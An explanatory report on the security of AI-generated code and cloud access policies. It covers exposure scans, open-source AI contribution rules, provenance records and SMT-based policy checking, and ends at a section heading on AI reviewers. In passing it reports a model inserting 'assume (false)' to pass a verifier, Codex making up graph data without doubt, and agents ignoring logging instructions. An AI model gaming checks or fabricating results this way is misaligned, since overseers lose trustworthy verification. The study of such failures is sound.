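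The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that a researcher showed that source code obtained this way contained database credentials. In a 2024 demonstration, Trail of Bits saw models write passwords into Terraform files. It also asked ChatGPT for a list of random passwords. The model wrote them directly, without running any code, and the firm expected that other people who asked would get the same list. This test can't establish that a model wrote the credentials in the Lovable projects, but it makes that explanation plausible. A password shared by many customers is also worse than one invented by a single careless engineer.

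### Missing comparisons

Several firms have scanned large numbers of live applications, so exposure rates are available. UpGuard looked for databases behind domains that showed signs of using Supabase. The German firm Crissy Field took Lovable projects from a public web archive, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli firm, counted public pages and files built with four services, including Lovable and Palmer's employer Replit.

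| Scan | What the researchers checked | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, 2025 | 1,645 showcased Lovable projects | Inadequate access rules | 10% |
| Crissy Field, 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Any records readable without a login | 71% |
| Crissy Field, 2026 | The same projects | Readable email addresses | 21% |
| UpGuard, 2026 | About 300,000 domains | Databases with readable tables | 5% |
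| Red Access, 2026 | 380,000 public pages and files | Sensitive corporate data | 1% |

The 71% includes records that their owners may have wanted to publish, such as a restaurant's menu. A scanner can't distinguish a menu from a customer list, so readable email addresses are a better sign of a real flaw. UpGuard looked for a table called "users", so it would have missed databases that use other names. The rise from Palmer's 10% to Crissy Field's 21% or 71% therefore isn't evidence that Lovable applications got worse.

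None of the scans includes a matched group of human-built applications. Clubic quotes UpGuard as saying that AI coding agents had created the sites it found, but Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that not all of the 16,326 databases were necessarily built with AI. Even a large AI share would be weak evidence that AI-built databases are more likely to be exposed, because Clubic reports that more than 60% of new Supabase databases are created with AI help. If human-built and AI-built databases were equally likely to be exposed, more than 60% of the exposed new ones would still be AI-built.

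People made the same mistake before AI systems built applications. In 2021, Check Point Research's *Mobile app developers' misconfiguration of third party services leave personal data* described a taxi app whose database returned passengers' names, locations and chats with drivers in response to one request. Strangers could also write to most of the open databases the firm found. *18th March 2024* (Willison, 2024) summarises a scan that found over 124 million unprotected records in 900 applications using Firebase, a Google service that also lets browsers query a database directly. Only 24% of the owners the researchers contacted fixed the problem, so Moltbook's quick repair is probably unusual.

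The companies' replies to the 2026 scans do little to explain the cause. Lovable told Crissy Field that the findings reflected a known, industry-wide problem with how people configure Supabase. According to Infobae, Supabase's head of security said that its projects are secure by default and that customers control their own settings. Many of those customers may not have known the settings existed.

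An exposure rate also depends on both the share of generated configurations that are flawed ($p$) and the catch rate ($d$), which a company needs to know separately. If 5% of deployed databases are exposed, it could be that 5% had a flaw and nobody checked any of them, or that half had a flaw and checks caught about 95% of those before deployment. The company would need to add a check in the first case and improve the generator in the second.

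These reports cover failures that outsiders can see, such as a database left open to the public. Excess permissions inside a company, such as a backup job that is allowed to delete invoices, are hidden from outsiders and mostly become public after an attack or an outage, so the small number of reported cases is not evidence that they are rare.

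## Rules that say who answers for a generated change

When researchers reported exposed databases, Lovable and Supabase both replied that customers are responsible for their own settings. An organisation can settle this kind of dispute in advance by writing down who answers for a generated change and what has to happen before anyone merges it.

Open-source projects publish their rules, so researchers can count them. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found policies on AI-assisted contributions in 245 of 2,000 popular GitHub repositories, and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of 92 separate policy files they tracked over time, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers have already revised about half of them.

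The table shows how many of the 281 policies contain each requirement. A policy can appear in several rows.

| Requirement | Policies | What it means for a generated backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| No generated code | 42 (14.9%) | Nobody may submit it, even if its permissions are right |
| Disclosure of AI use | 137 (48.8%) | It arrives with a label, with or without the asterisk |
| A human contributor who answers for the change | 122 (43.4%) | Someone is responsible if the job deletes invoices |
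| High human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or explaining the change | 189 (67.3%) | Someone should have read it before submitting it |

Most of the policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions. None exempts contributors from accountability, though 159 don't mention it. Hora and colleagues didn't count rules that require extra sign-off for sensitive files or rules that treat generated code as untrusted, but some government and company guidance contains both.

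In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) studied the reasons behind the rules of 209 projects. Of these projects, 118 come from an earlier study by Hora and Robbes, so the two surveys overlap. Most of the others come from a list compiled by volunteers, in which 36% of projects ban AI. Robles and German therefore warn against using their counts to estimate how common each rule is.

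### Bans and their reasons

Projects that ban AI contributions rarely cite security as a reason. Of the 42 such projects in Robles and German's sample, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, 33 cite code quality, 24 cite uncertainty about copyright and licences, and three cite security (a project can give several reasons). When the researchers grouped the bans by main motive, they put 18 under quality, 16 under legal uncertainty and eight under ethics.

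Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's computers, bans generated code over copyright. Its maintainers argue that models learn from copyrighted text, which might include "confidential or leaked material owned by Apple". Because they object to where the code came from, the ban applies even to a generated access policy that passes every security check.

Fifteen of the projects also cite the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. A contributor can't honestly certify text if nobody can trace its source. Copyright is probably a minor concern for a company's own access policies, since AWS's grammar determines most of the text, but the burden on reviewers applies to companies too.

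Bans also depend on contributors' honesty, because maintainers can't reliably tell a generated policy or code file from a hand-written one. The Java project OpenJDK, for example, lets contributors use AI tools privately to understand, debug and review code, but not submit what the tools generate.

### A person who signs for the change

The Linux kernel project requires a named person to answer for every change. If it accepted access policies, the message attached to the backup policy might look like this:

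```
backup: add access policy for the invoice job

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Jane Doe <jane@example.com>
```

The last two lines are trailers, structured lines at the end of the message that the version-control system Git stores with each change. Jane certifies the DCO with the `Signed-off-by` line. As of August 2026, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding that line, because "Only humans can legally certify" the DCO. The document also makes Jane responsible for reviewing all the generated code and for the whole contribution.

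According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule goes back to a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. The developer Sasha Levin promised to write down the consensus but didn't commit to enforcing it.

Other organisations also hold developers responsible for the generated code they commit. Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, tells its programmers, "You own every line you commit, generated or not." It also tells them to review generated code as they would a teammate's and run the same scanners on it. Red Hat, which sells Linux software, says, "AI doesn't sign commits, developers do." Red Hat also helped the Fedora Project, which makes a free version of Linux, write an AI contribution policy.

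A few projects require much less. Hora and colleagues quote one, the browser extension Gemini Voyager, whose contributors "do not need to fully understand every line" an agent wrote.

Naming an engineer who signs for the policy tells colleagues whom to call when the backup job deletes something, but it doesn't give her the knowledge to find the policy's fault. If she believes that `s3:*` is the normal way to give a job access to a bucket, she can read every line, sign in good faith and still miss the flaw she will answer for. People who use AI assistants may be especially prone to this, given the misplaced confidence that Perry and colleagues found.

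Robles and German found five open-source projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, that exempt trusted maintainers from their AI rules and let them use AI at their own discretion. These projects treat a maintainer's past work as evidence of her judgement, which is reasonable if she applies that judgement to what the AI writes.

### Sensitive files and untrusted input

Defra requires its teams to run SonarQube, a program that scans code for known faults, and generated code must pass the scan before anyone merges it. A person must also review the code, and security-critical paths need a second reviewer. A generated backup policy would therefore need a passing scan and two reviewers, provided that somebody has classified access policies as security-critical.

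That classification is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company requires a second reviewer for every change in its `policies` folder. A one-line Terraform change that adds the payroll bucket to the nightly backups gives the backup job access to payroll records, but it gets only an ordinary review because it is in a variables file elsewhere.

Rules based on size have a similar weakness. Hora and colleagues quote the policy of the Godot game engine, which treats any change under 15 lines as trivial unless someone shows otherwise. The threshold comes partly from copyright, since very short texts generally don't qualify for protection. Godot also tells maintainers to consider complexity and the risk of merging, but a company that copied only the threshold would class the whole 11-line backup policy as trivial.

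Robles and German describe a better way to decide which contributions need stricter rules, based on whether tests can catch the errors. NumPy, SciPy and several other projects accept generated code if contributors disclose it, but prohibit AI-written bug reports. Robles and German explain that tests can separate correct code from incorrect code, while a report of a nonexistent bug looks real until someone spends time trying to reproduce it. By that reasoning, AI-generated access policies also need stricter rules, because ordinary tests don't reveal excess permissions.

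The phrase "untrusted input" can mean different things in these documents. Defra's instruction to "Treat AI output as untrusted input" heads a passage about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the AI system reads. The instruction limits what AI output may trigger without human approval and isn't a rule for reviewing generated code.

Red Hat applies the phrase to the code itself, which it says developers should treat as "untrusted input until validated". Whether this amounts to "untrusted by default" depends on what counts as validation. Red Hat recommends several automatic scans followed by a human review, and people make the final decision to merge. If none of those scans compares the policy with what the backup job needs, then for excess permissions the rule amounts to trust after review.

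### When the prompter counts as the author

A rule may make an engineer responsible for the changes her agent writes without specifying whether she can also review them. If she counts as their author, her approval isn't an independent review.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) settles who answers for a generated change to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion power plant. TMAP8 follows NQA-1, a nuclear industry quality standard that requires someone other than the originator of a change to verify it. NQA-1 was written on the assumption that people write the code.

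Bhave and colleagues propose that the person directing the agent is the author, however much of the code the agent produced. Under their proposal, someone else must then verify the change. An AI agent can't fill that role, even one assigned to look for faults, though it may help improve the work before the human review.

Under the proposal, a change starts with a written issue that explains its purpose. The developer directs the agent, records how much AI was involved in each change and stores the session log. Automated tests run on the result, and another person then reviews it and decides whether to accept it.

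The researchers tried this on two additions to TMAP8 that compare its predictions with published experiments. In the first, Claude Code reproduced an existing mathematical model but left out a term for tritium that escapes as heat repairs damage in the material. The paper describing the model was ambiguous about this term. The program still ran, but it overestimated the trapped tritium. Human review and extensive testing found the mistake, which automated checks alone had missed.

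In the second, the researchers asked Codex to read data points off a published graph. Codex ignored some points and made up others without expressing any doubt, and a person eventually did the work by hand.

These examples show that a knowledgeable person can catch plausible errors that automated checks miss. They are weaker evidence for requiring a second person, because Bhave and colleagues don't specify whether the developer or the independent reviewer found the missing term. The main argument for separating the two roles is the older one for separation of duty, that someone who has spent hours steering an agent towards a solution may have trouble seeing its flaws.

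The second person also needs a source of information that the agent didn't use, such as the backup script, because she may misread an ambiguous request the same way the agent did.

Requiring a separate reviewer limits how much time an agent saves. Bhave and colleagues estimate, without a controlled comparison, that an agent cut the work on such an addition from four or five days to about six hours. The reviewer's work doesn't shrink in proportion, and in both cases the agent tended to produce solutions more complicated than necessary.

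### What a provenance record establishes

A trailer such as `Assisted-by: LLM` is the simplest provenance record. Anyone can type it, leave it out or delete it, so its value depends on the honesty of the people who handle the change. It also applies to the whole change, so it doesn't show which lines the model wrote.

A signed statement is harder to tamper with. For the backup policy, it could work like this:

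1. The company's build system runs the required checks on the policy file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The build system writes a statement with the hash, the account that submitted the file, and the checks that ran, with their results.
3. It signs the statement with a secret key.
4. Before deployment, another program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and confirms that the statement lists every required check.

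Two public specifications, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), define standard formats for these records. If someone adds `s3:DeleteObject` after the checks run, the hash no longer matches and the deployment stops.

But if the agent included `s3:DeleteObject` from the start, and the only check was a scan for wildcards, the policy is wrong even though the record is complete and accurate. A signature establishes who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true or that the file is safe. If the agent can use the signing key, it can sign a claim that a check passed when the check never ran.

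Signing doesn't solve the authorship problem either. The build system can record which account submitted the file, but it usually can't detect whether a person or a model wrote it. If the engineer leaves out the trailer, the signed record will show her account but not that an AI system was involved.

From a session log, a reviewer could also learn that the engineer asked for a job that reads one bucket, and compare that request with the permissions. Bhave and colleagues require such logs so that others can trace how a change came about. They found that AI-written summaries of the logs left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions, so they propose telling the agent to preserve key decisions and prompts. They also suggest compressing or simplifying older logs, because the raw files take up a lot of space.

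Agents don't always follow instructions to keep such records. In long sessions, Bhave and colleagues' agents neglected requirements written in the project's instruction file. The researchers recommend adding the log automatically with a pre-commit hook, a small program that Git runs before it records a change. A hook is more reliable than an instruction, but Git has an option to skip the hook, so a company that depends on the record also has to verify it on a server the agent doesn't control.

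### Mixed authorship

Many changes have both a human and an AI author, and projects label them differently. Kornia, a computer-vision project quoted by Hora and colleagues, asks contributors to choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". It admits that the line between the last two is unclear and promises not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one. The AI assistant project PicoClaw also has three levels, but its "Mostly Human-written" level covers changes with some AI suggestions as well as changes with none.

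The share of text that an AI system wrote is a poor measure of its influence on an access policy. Suppose an engineer writes 10 of the backup policy's 11 lines herself and lets the agent fill in the action line. She could fairly call the policy mostly human-written, but the agent chose every permission in it.

Projects also disagree about where and how to disclose AI use. Of the 105 disclosure locations that Hora and colleagues found in the policies, 68 were pull request descriptions and 28 were commit messages. RustPython requires an `Assisted-by` trailer with the tool and model version, and forbids the `Co-authored-by` trailer that some agents add by default. The Python library Requests tells contributors to remove any trailer naming a model as co-author and "take full ownership of every line". Removing the trailer makes it clear that a human is responsible, but also removes part of the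 provenance record.

Rules can also affect whether people disclose AI use honestly. The project behind Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, promises not to penalize AI use but rejects pull requests if maintainers suspect undisclosed use. This gives contributors a reason to label their changes, as long as reviewers don't treat labelled changes worse.

### When nearly every change carries a label

Hora and colleagues cite estimates that by early 2026 nearly 30% of GitHub projects, and 76% of new ones, had adopted coding agents. As agents write more of the changes, an AI label becomes less useful to reviewers deciding where to look.

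Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents write 80 of a company's 100 changes, and that 30% of the generated changes and 10% of the human ones are flawed. If every author discloses using an agent, the labels accurately mark the group with the higher flaw rate, but a reviewer who gives labelled changes extra time has to do so for four changes out of five.

If only half of the generated changes are labelled, the 60 unlabelled changes consist of 40 generated ones, 12 of them flawed, and 20 human-written ones, two of them flawed. About 23% of the unlabelled changes are then flawed, not far below the 30% for labelled changes, so a missing label is little reason to review a change less carefully.

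In July 2026, kernel developers argued about what the kernel's trailer should disclose. It used to name the tool and model version. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to replace these details with "LLM", on the grounds that they gave AI companies free advertising and provided "little or no useful information". Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the trailers from changes before applying them.

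Layton, another kernel developer, proposed abolishing the trailer. He argued that not everyone used it and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting the information. The August version of the kernel's rule kept the trailer but dropped the model's name. Konstantin Ryabitsev had suggested adding how the contributor used the model, as in `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. This detail would remain useful even if every change carried a label, because a reviewer who sees that a model wrote both the code and its tests knows to rely less on the tests.

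Policies may still change how people behave. According to a summary by Hora and colleagues, *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished*, a 2026 study of 385 policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, found more disclosure, more engagement by maintainers and richer discussion in reviews after projects adopted a policy. The results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch faults. Reviewers could discuss a change at greater length and still approve an unnecessary permission.

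Layton's question about purpose has at least one good answer, even when every change carries a label. If a company discovers that a particular model often adds `s3:DeleteObject` to backup policies, it will want to find every policy that model wrote. It can easily search for them if the trailer gives the model's name and version, but a search for `Assisted-by: LLM` would return every generated policy in the company. Few projects collect this information. Of the 122 disclosure requirements that Hora and colleagues recorded, only nine required the model version.

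## Automatic checks that do not depend on the author

A label saying that AI wrote a change matters much less if no change can take effect until it passes an independent check. The company then has to trust the checking program and the statement of what the job may do, but not the coding agent.

### Code that arrives with a proof

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes an automatic check for programs from untrusted sources. Such programs can run faster inside an operating system's kernel, but a bad program there can corrupt everything else.

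In Necula's scheme, the recipient publishes a safety policy, a set of formal rules for foreign code, such as which parts of memory it may read. The producer supplies a program together with a proof that it obeys the rules. The recipient works out from the program and the rules what the proof has to establish, so the producer can't substitute a proof of something else. A small program called a validator then checks the proof, and the recipient runs the code if the proof is valid.

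The recipient doesn't need to know who the producer is. Necula points out that a digital signature wouldn't be enough, because trusted people make mistakes too. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, validation usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

The scheme is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two variables, $x$ and $y$, that can each be true or false, and four conditions:

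1. $x$ is true or $y$ is true.
2. $x$ is true or $y$ is false.
3. $x$ is false or $y$ is true.
4. $x$ is false or $y$ is false.

No values of $x$ and $y$ satisfy all four conditions. If $x$ were false, conditions 1 and 2 would require $y$ to be both true and false, so $x$ must be true. But then conditions 3 and 4 require $y$ to be both true and false. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, and a program may have to search for a long time to find the steps of such a proof, but a checker that receives the steps only has to confirm each one.

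In Necula's scheme, the recipient still has to trust the validator and its own safety policy. If the policy permits something harmful, code with a valid proof can still do it.

### Syntax checks and policy as code

An access policy is simple enough for the company to do all the checking itself, so the agent doesn't have to supply a proof. Suppose the company runs every policy through a series of checks before deployment. The first, AWS's grammar check, rejects a file with a missing bracket but accepts `s3:*`.

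The next step is policy as code, which means deployment rules written so that a program can accept or reject a configuration automatically. A rule against wildcards could look like this in Python:

```
for statement in policy["Statement"]:
    if statement["Effect"] == "Allow" and "*" in str(statement.get("Action", "")):
        reject("An allowed action contains a wildcard")
```

This rule stops `s3:*` whoever wrote it, but it accepts a policy that lists `s3:DeleteObject` by name. It also accepts a statement that uses `NotAction`, an AWS field that covers every action except the ones it lists:

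```
"Effect": "Allow",
"NotAction": "s3:DeleteBucket"
```

With the invoice bucket and its files as the resource, this statement lets the job delete every invoice, although no action contains an asterisk.

The rule also rejects some sound policies. In AWS, a deny statement overrides an allow statement. A policy that allows `s3:*` and then denies everything except listing and reading therefore grants exactly the right permissions, but the rule rejects it because of the asterisk.

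AWS researchers Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe the same weakness in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). They write that some customers had built checks for patterns such as wildcards, and they call these checks helpful but unsound because they don't fully account for what the policy language means. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* also warns that such tools produce both false alarms and missed problems.

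Backes and colleagues give an example that a human reader could easily miss too. A policy for a message queue lets anyone send a message if it comes from a source called `mytopic`. If the policy checks this with the operator `ArnEquals`, AWS refuses a request that names no source. `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` checks the source only when the request names one, so anyone can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out.

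### Looking for a forbidden request

A more reliable check compares what two policies allow, however they are worded. An engineer writes a reference policy that allows the backup job to list and read the invoices and nothing else. The check then looks for a request that the generated policy allows and the reference policy forbids.

To do this, a program turns each policy into a logical formula. A request has an action $a$ and a resource $r$. (The principal can be left out here, because both policies are for the same job.) Let $I$ be the set that contains the invoice bucket and every file in it. The generated policy $G$ allows a request if

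$$G(a,r) = (a \text{ begins with } \texttt{s3:}) \land (r \in I),$$

and the reference policy $R$ allows it if

$$R(a,r) = (a = \texttt{s3:ListBucket} \lor a = \texttt{s3:GetObject}) \land (r \in I).$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". The check asks whether any $a$ and $r$ make this formula true:

$$G(a,r) \land \neg R(a,r).$$

An SMT solver can answer the question. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories.) It is a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or establishes that none exist. For the policy with the wildcard, one solution is

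$$a = \texttt{s3:DeleteObject}, \qquad r = \texttt{company-invoices/march.pdf}.$$

An engineer can confirm this counterexample by hand. The action begins with `s3:` and the file is in the invoice bucket, so the generated policy allows the request. The reference policy lists only two actions, and this is not one of them, so it forbids the request.

The same request is a counterexample to the policy that lists deletion by name and to the one with `NotAction`. If the agent wrote the right two actions with `"Resource": "*"`, a counterexample would be a request to read a file in the payroll bucket. A correct policy passes because the formula requires an action that is both on the list of two and not on it, and no such action exists. The policy that combines `s3:*` with a deny statement also passes, correctly.

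A policy that allows nothing would also pass, because it allows nothing that the reference forbids. The company therefore needs a second query to find any request that the job must make but the generated policy forbids. Backes and colleagues call the two kinds of reference policy upper and lower bounds.

### Policy comparison at AWS

Backes and colleagues built this comparison into a tool called Zelkova, which several AWS services use. In its formulas, a policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches and no deny statement does. Users write their bounds in the AWS policy language, so they don't have to learn a logical notation.

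Translating the pattern `ab*bc` into logic as "begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`" would wrongly match the text `abc`, where the two parts overlap, so Zelkova has to exclude that case explicitly. A mistake in the translation could produce a wrong answer even if the solver works perfectly. The translation is therefore part of the trusted base, the parts of a system that must be correct for its security claim to hold.

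These comparisons can in theory be extremely slow, but Zelkova completed 99% of one million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds. In 2018, AWS ran it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Zelkova returns "unknown" if a query contains something it can't handle or the solver runs out of time. A company that uses such a tool as a gate has to treat "unknown" as a failure, or an agent could get a policy through by making it too complicated to analyse.

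At that time, Zelkova could report that one policy was more permissive than another but didn't give the user an example request. Backes and colleagues planned to add this.

Companies other than cloud providers use the method too. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe a system that their software company, Stedi, built on the widely used solver Z3. Stedi uses it to help show that its own accounts can never reach customer data.

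Checking one policy at a time can still give the wrong answer, because AWS combines several policies to decide on a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025) gives an example with a role called Ace in one AWS account and a photo bucket in another. The bucket's policy gives access to Ace's account as a whole, and Ace's own policy allows reading the bucket. Together the two policies let Ace read the photos, but neither is enough alone. A tool that checks only the bucket's policy finds no mention of Ace and wrongly reports that AWS will refuse the request.

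Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how AWS combines policies. They compared their model with AWS's real authorisation software on about 1,500 test cases, and the two agreed every time. The tests also exposed two cases that AWS's public documentation didn't describe properly. Combining policies takes longer, but 99% of answers arrived within 349 milliseconds.

Amazon uses this model to check changes to organisation-wide permission limits before it applies them. The check looks for new access that nobody should ever have and for the loss of permissions that applications need. For the backup job, a combined check could find a second policy that allows deletion, but only if it receives the policies from the live account as well as those in the repository.

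Neither of these AWS papers concerns AI-generated policies, but their results should carry over, because a policy translates to the same formula whoever wrote it. The papers don't measure how many bad policies the checks stopped. If the translation and the solver are correct, the checks should catch close to 100% of policies that allow anything beyond the reference policy. That is a narrow property, and how much it protects the company depends on the reference policy.

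### Trial deployment, staged release and rollback

After the comparison, the company can run the job in a test account with copies of a few invoices. This trial can reveal required permissions that nobody wrote down. For example, if the company encrypts its invoices with its own key, the job needs permission to use that key. If both the generated policy and the reference policy omit this permission, the policies match but the job fails.

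The company can limit the damage from a bad policy during the trial with a permissions boundary, an additional AWS policy that caps what a role's own policies can grant. If the boundary allows only listing and reading, a job with `s3:*` still can't delete anything. However, the job runs normally, so the boundary doesn't reveal that the job's policy is too broad.

A test could reveal excess permissions by trying the 104 of S3's 106 actions that the backup job doesn't need and confirming that AWS refuses each one, but it would leave other buckets and other services untested. AWS warns on its open-source blog that testing specific scenarios catches only obvious problems, whereas a solver query covers every possible request.

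Another method is to record which actions the job uses and remove permission for the rest. This works without a reference policy, but a short trial will miss permissions the job needs only once a year.

In a staged release, the company applies a change to a small part of its systems and waits before continuing. Suppose a generated change affects 100 backup jobs, and the company starts with five. If the change breaks them, five jobs fail instead of 100, and the company can roll back the change by restoring the previous version of the file.

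If the change instead lets the jobs delete invoices, the first five run normally and so do the other 95. Staged release helps only when something goes visibly wrong before the last stage. An alarm for any attempt by a backup job to do more than list or read would reveal the fault, but only once somebody or something uses the permission, and rolling back the policy doesn't restore a deleted invoice.

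The table shows what each step would do with a faulty backup policy that reached it, assuming the trial only checks whether the job works.

| Fault in the policy | Grammar check | Wildcard rule | Comparison with reference policies | Trial and staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s3:*` | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Miss it |
| `s3:DeleteObject`, listed by name | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Miss it |
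| No permission to read the invoices | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if there is a lower bound | Catch it |
| No permission to use the encryption key, which the references also omit | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it |
| `s3:DeleteObject`, which the reference also allows by mistake | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it |

### Models paired with verifiers

Access policies are easy to compare because the policy language has no loops and no arithmetic. For ordinary programs, a verifier usually needs a proof, and several research groups now have language models write both the program and the proof, as de Moura proposes.

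Philipp's project is an extreme case. He had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write about 45,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human read the code or the proofs.

The agents had to build checkers, programs that check solvers' answers, and prove each one correct. When a solver finds a forbidden request, anyone can confirm it, but when it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect. Philipp therefore made solvers write out their reasoning as a certificate, a list of small steps like those in the example with $x$ and $y$. An answer counts only if a checker confirms the steps.

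To test this, Philipp used 3,726 queries that the verifier Verus generated while checking 20 Rust packages. Verus uses Z3 to determine, in effect, whether any input could make a program violate its specification. Two separately written checkers confirmed 3,710 of Z3's answers, and a third confirmed the other 16. Confirming the answers took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the original verification. Philipp doesn't report what the agents' work cost.

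Seventeen of the packages were the project's own examples and the other three were the checkers themselves, so the perfect score doesn't predict how well the checkers would do on other people's code. Philipp mentions access policies only as future work.

The project does show why a company might want to check its solver. Philipp found formulas for which Z3 reported that no solution exists when there is one. Zelkova uses Z3 among other solvers and accepts whichever answer comes first. The faults Philipp found involve finite sets or unusual settings for integer division, and the formulas that Backes and colleagues describe use neither, so the faults are not evidence that Zelkova gives wrong answers. But a policy check that accepts a solver's "no" without a certificate still depends on the solver being correct.

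Models can also exploit weaknesses in the verifier. Philipp reports that the model in an earlier system, AlphaVerus, learned to insert `assume (false)`, which makes Verus accept any claim that follows. Another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe. When Philipp planted faults to test his own project, the verified checkers stopped every false proof, but the ordinary tools that protect the specifications and enforce the process had six gaps, which he then closed.

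Philipp also describes work by Ho and colleagues in which agents write proofs about cryptographic code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library and Lean checks them. The checking relies on Lean's small kernel and partly on its compiler.

Some designs apply the same division to whole business processes. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a system for medical and other workflows with explicit trust boundaries. The system does not trust outside services or the AI assistant, which may only make suggestions. It trusts a conventional program that turns approved diagrams into code, the verifier that checks the result, and the engine that runs it.

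GraphFlow doesn't yet show that this works. In a year-long pilot at three clinics, 97.08% of 8,728 workflow runs completed, but the pilot used an early prototype without the verified part. The figure also measures only whether a request to create an order in the clinic's record system succeeded. An access policy with `s3:*` would do well on a similar measure because it allows every S3 action, including those the task doesn't need.

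### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to all these designs is that they move trust to the specification rather than removing it. Philipp agrees, and considers the specifications the most important part that must still be trusted.

Moving trust to a specification can still be worthwhile, because the specification is often much shorter than what it governs. In Philipp's project, the specifications that need human review total about 5,100 lines, compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The backup policy has only 11 lines, so the saving is smaller, but a reference policy can cover many generated versions over the years.

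A short specification can still be wrong, and automatic checks may miss the error. Separate AI agents reviewed one specification six times before Philipp's project settled it, and four of those reviews found faults. The project's own validation program had reported complete success every time.

The problem is worse if the same model writes both the specification and the configuration. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for "permissions to back up the invoices and clear out old copies". She means old copies in the backup bucket, but the agent interprets this as old files in the invoice bucket. It adds `s3:DeleteObject` for the invoice bucket to the generated policy and then to the reference policy. The solver finds no difference, so the policy passes.

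In an invented example, the agent misreads 10% of such requests. If an engineer writes the reference policy and independently makes the same mistake 5% of the time, the check lets through a wrong policy in 0.5% of cases. If the agent writes both files and always repeats its own misreading, a wrong policy gets through in 10% of cases, the same as with no check. The check would still catch a slip that appears in only one of the files, such as a stray asterisk.

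Philipp also faces this problem, because nearly all his agents used the same model. They worked in separate sessions and didn't see each other's output, but he notes that this doesn't make their errors independent. Different proof-checking programs limit the harm from shared errors in proofs, but they don't help if the agents share a misunderstanding of what to prove. Philipp suggests using a second family of models to reduce that risk.

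One option is to have people write short rules. An engineer can read the backup script and list the two actions and one bucket it needs in a few minutes, but a company with 300 jobs then has 300 reference policies to maintain. A single rule such as "no backup job may delete anything" is easier to maintain and covers every job. But it would let the invoice job read the payroll bucket, because it only forbids deletion.

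The reference policies need the same protection from the agent as the pipeline files. People also find it hard to state what they want. *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), a talk about bringing this technology to AWS customers, lists "getting users to specify correctness" among the difficulties.

Platform providers can avoid that difficulty with safe defaults. AWS's Block Public Access feature stops customers from accidentally opening their storage buckets to the public, and *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* reports that it is built on Zelkova. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS wanted a definition of "public" that needed no information from the customer. Its definition treats access as public for anyone outside the limited set of accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted.

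A default like this would protect the company's invoices from strangers even if an agent wrote both the policy and the reference. It can't stop the backup job from deleting them, because a policy that lets one named job delete invoices doesn't grant public access.

The company can also test its checks by keeping a set of policies that must fail, including one with `s3:*`, one that lists deletion by name and one with `NotAction`. It runs them through the pipeline whenever somebody changes a rule, and if any of them passes, the rule no longer works.

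Philipp reports that a reviewer deliberately made 18 changes to an agent-written program that reads solver queries and that no human had checked. The agent's own tests missed 15 of the changes, including three that could have led to false claims being accepted. With 101 new tests, the project caught all 18.

These tests cover only mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and they depend on someone knowing what counts as bad. For example, a backup policy that allows deletion belongs in the collection only if a person who understands the backup job has decided that the job should never delete an invoice.

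## AI models as reviewers of AI-written changes

A language model can review a policy without the written rules that a solver needs. A company can give a second model the backup policy, the backup script and the engineer's request, and ask whether the job has more access than it needs. The model might detect that the script never deletes anything, which a rule that checks for wildcards can't do. Whether this amounts to an independent check depends on how many flaws the second model finds, and on whether it misses the same ones as the model that wrote the policy.

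### Finding flaws in configuration files

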